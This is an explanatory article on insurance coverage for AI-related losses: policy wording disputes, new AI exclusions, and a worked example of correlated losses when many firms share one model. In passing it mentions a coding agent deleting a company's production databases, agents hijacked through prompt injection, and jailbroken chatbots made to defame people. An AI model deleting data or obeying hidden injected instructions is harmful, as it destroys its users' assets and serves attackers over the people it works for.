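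*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026. If a human intruder had deleted them, the company would have had a straightforward cyber claim.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker has no permission to use the system, but the agent that carries out the hidden instruction does. Leung and colleagues use this as an example of contested wording, because a policy may pay only for "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The customer can argue that the attacker gained access through the agent, and the insurer can reply that every action came from an authorised account. Neither argument depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the hidden instruction, so the same dispute would arise if one AI attacked another this way.

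Zhu suggests that insurers ask what a company has allowed its AI to do, and treat that as a main factor in the price. A chatbot that drafts emails creates less risk than the same model with access to a payment system. An insurer can check these permissions before it sells a policy, and they affect the loss regardless of who attacks.

It may also be unclear which of a company's policies covers an AI loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a September study by the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM. The study describes four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud that uses a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and a breakdown at an important AI provider. Each involves different policies, which the study doesn't name. A company with several policies could still find that each insurer expects another to pay.

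### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers now exclude losses because AI was involved. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
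- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under policies for products and completed work.

All three forms change general liability policies, which pay when a company harms other people. They don't change cyber policies, so they wouldn't affect a claim for a ransom or for rebuilding a database. If an attacker jailbroke a company's chatbot and made it defame somebody, that person might sue the company, and an insurer that had adopted either of the first two forms could refuse to pay.

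Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the short text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI without specifying whose AI. Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 threats as clearly excluded by these forms, but warn that a literal reading could exclude many more.

Another kind of exclusion explicitly applies to outsiders' AI. In April 2026, Hopkins showed the Lloyd's Market Association a specimen "absolute exclusion" for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity" (*AI and Policy Wordings*, 2026). It also excludes claims over the insured's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced an exclusion that begins with almost the same words.

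Under this wording, an attacker's use of AI could determine who pays. Suppose an intruder steals a company's customer records, and the customers sue the directors for poor security. The directors' liability policy might cover the claim if the intruder typed the commands himself, but if he used an AI agent, the insurer could argue that the claim arose from somebody's use of AI. The insurer would need evidence of the agent, which victims often don't have. But attackers use AI often enough that insurers could use this argument to refuse many claims that have little to do with the policyholder's own AI.

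People in the industry disagree about how quickly AI exclusions are spreading. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the Verisk forms immediately.

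In August, by contrast, Claims Journal reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, and that only some were discussing exclusions. Both accounts can be right, because the new exclusions are mainly in liability policies. A company could lose its cover for claims by people an attack harmed while still being covered for the cost of repairing its own systems.

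### Amplifier or separate risk

Serene Davis, head of cyber insurance at QBE, told Reuters that her company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE's cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* similarly predicts that many AI incidents will reach insurers as familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. A Beazley spokesperson said that companies want their broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that the insurer was developing new cover as these risks emerged.

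The analytics firm CyberCube comes closest to the opposite view. Its *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026) argues that insurers may have to change how they choose customers and model losses, because AI makes attacks faster, larger and better coordinated. According to Insurance Times (2026), CyberCube's report suggested that insurers currently treat AI threats as a risk multiplier instead of a distinct class of risk. That could be a criticism or simply a description, so it is unclear whether CyberCube wants a separate class.

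Much of CyberCube's evidence fits QBE's position. It shows attackers more quickly exploiting common weaknesses that insurers already ask customers about, such as badly configured accounts and outdated software. But its author, William Altman, draws one new conclusion, that if AI lets an attacker cause damage before anyone can respond, the size of a business interruption claim may depend more on how fast the company recovers than on how well it prevents break-ins.

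His other argument is harder to reconcile with the idea of AI as an amplifier. Companies increasingly depend on a small number of AI and cloud providers, which he expects to produce "correlated losses rather than isolated events". An insurer can raise premiums to cover more frequent claims, but it has a different problem if the claims all arrive in the same year. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also describes AI as both a force multiplier for attackers and a new target.

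### One thousand firms and one model

In an example with invented numbers, an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to an attack on its AI agent in any year. The insurer should expect 10 losses a year, totalling $10 million, whatever causes them.

If the losses are independent, the number stays fairly close to 10, and the insurer would pay for more than 20 only about once in 660 years. If instead all 1,000 firms run the same model, and an attack works on either all of them or none, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion. The table adds a third case, in which the firms are divided equally among ten models that fail independently.

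| | Independent losses | Ten models, 100 firms each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without losses | 0.004% | 90% | 99% |
| Loss in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Premium needed per firm | About $11,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The premium in the last row is the average loss, $10,000 per firm, plus the cost of keeping enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. The example assumes that investors want 5 per cent a year for putting that capital at risk. With one shared model, the capital costs $50 million a year, or $50,000 per firm. Few firms would pay $60,000 a year to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, so the lack of independence also makes the premium unaffordable.

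An amplifier would cause much less trouble. If AI doubled each firm's chance of a loss to 2 per cent but the losses stayed independent, the average would double to $20 million, while the 1-in-200 loss would rise only from $19 million to about $32 million. The insurer could stay in business by roughly doubling its premiums.

The insurer may not see the risk from a shared model in its own records. It has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, which would make the business look very profitable. A competitor with the same experience might cut its prices to win customers, and its claims data would not show that it was charging too little.

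Real losses should fall somewhere between the extremes. Firms that use the same model give their agents different permissions and filters, so one attack is unlikely to work on all of them. An AI attacker could increase losses, though, because once it has found an instruction that hijacks one firm's agent, it can try variations on the others within hours, possibly before the model's developer has a fix. A human gang could also share the instruction, but would take longer to adapt it to a thousand different companies.

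Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only truly new insurance problem among the threats they studied. They found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when a leading model fails. They discuss several possible remedies. Companies can arrange a second model provider, which moves them from the last column of the table towards the middle one. Firms in the same industry can set up their own insurer and pool their smaller losses. Investors can buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Nobody has issued one for AI, partly because there is no agreed measure of an AI disaster. Governments could also pay for the most extreme losses, as the United States does for terrorism, but Leung and colleagues expect that to come last, if at all.

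Clauses about state-backed attacks only partly protect an insurer from such a year. Lloyd's introduced its requirements to control large simultaneous losses, but Turk acknowledges that states aren't the only source of such losses and that many state attacks don't cause them. If a criminal's agent, or an agent that nobody had told to attack, hijacked the same model at 1,000 firms, the clauses would not apply and the insurer would owe the full $1 billion.

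This may be why some insurers are discussing a different exclusion. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that one concern is an event in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. An exclusion for such events would depend on what had failed, so insurers wouldn't have to prove who attacked. But a customer using a popular model would lose its cover because so many other firms used the same one, which the customer can't check when buying the policy.
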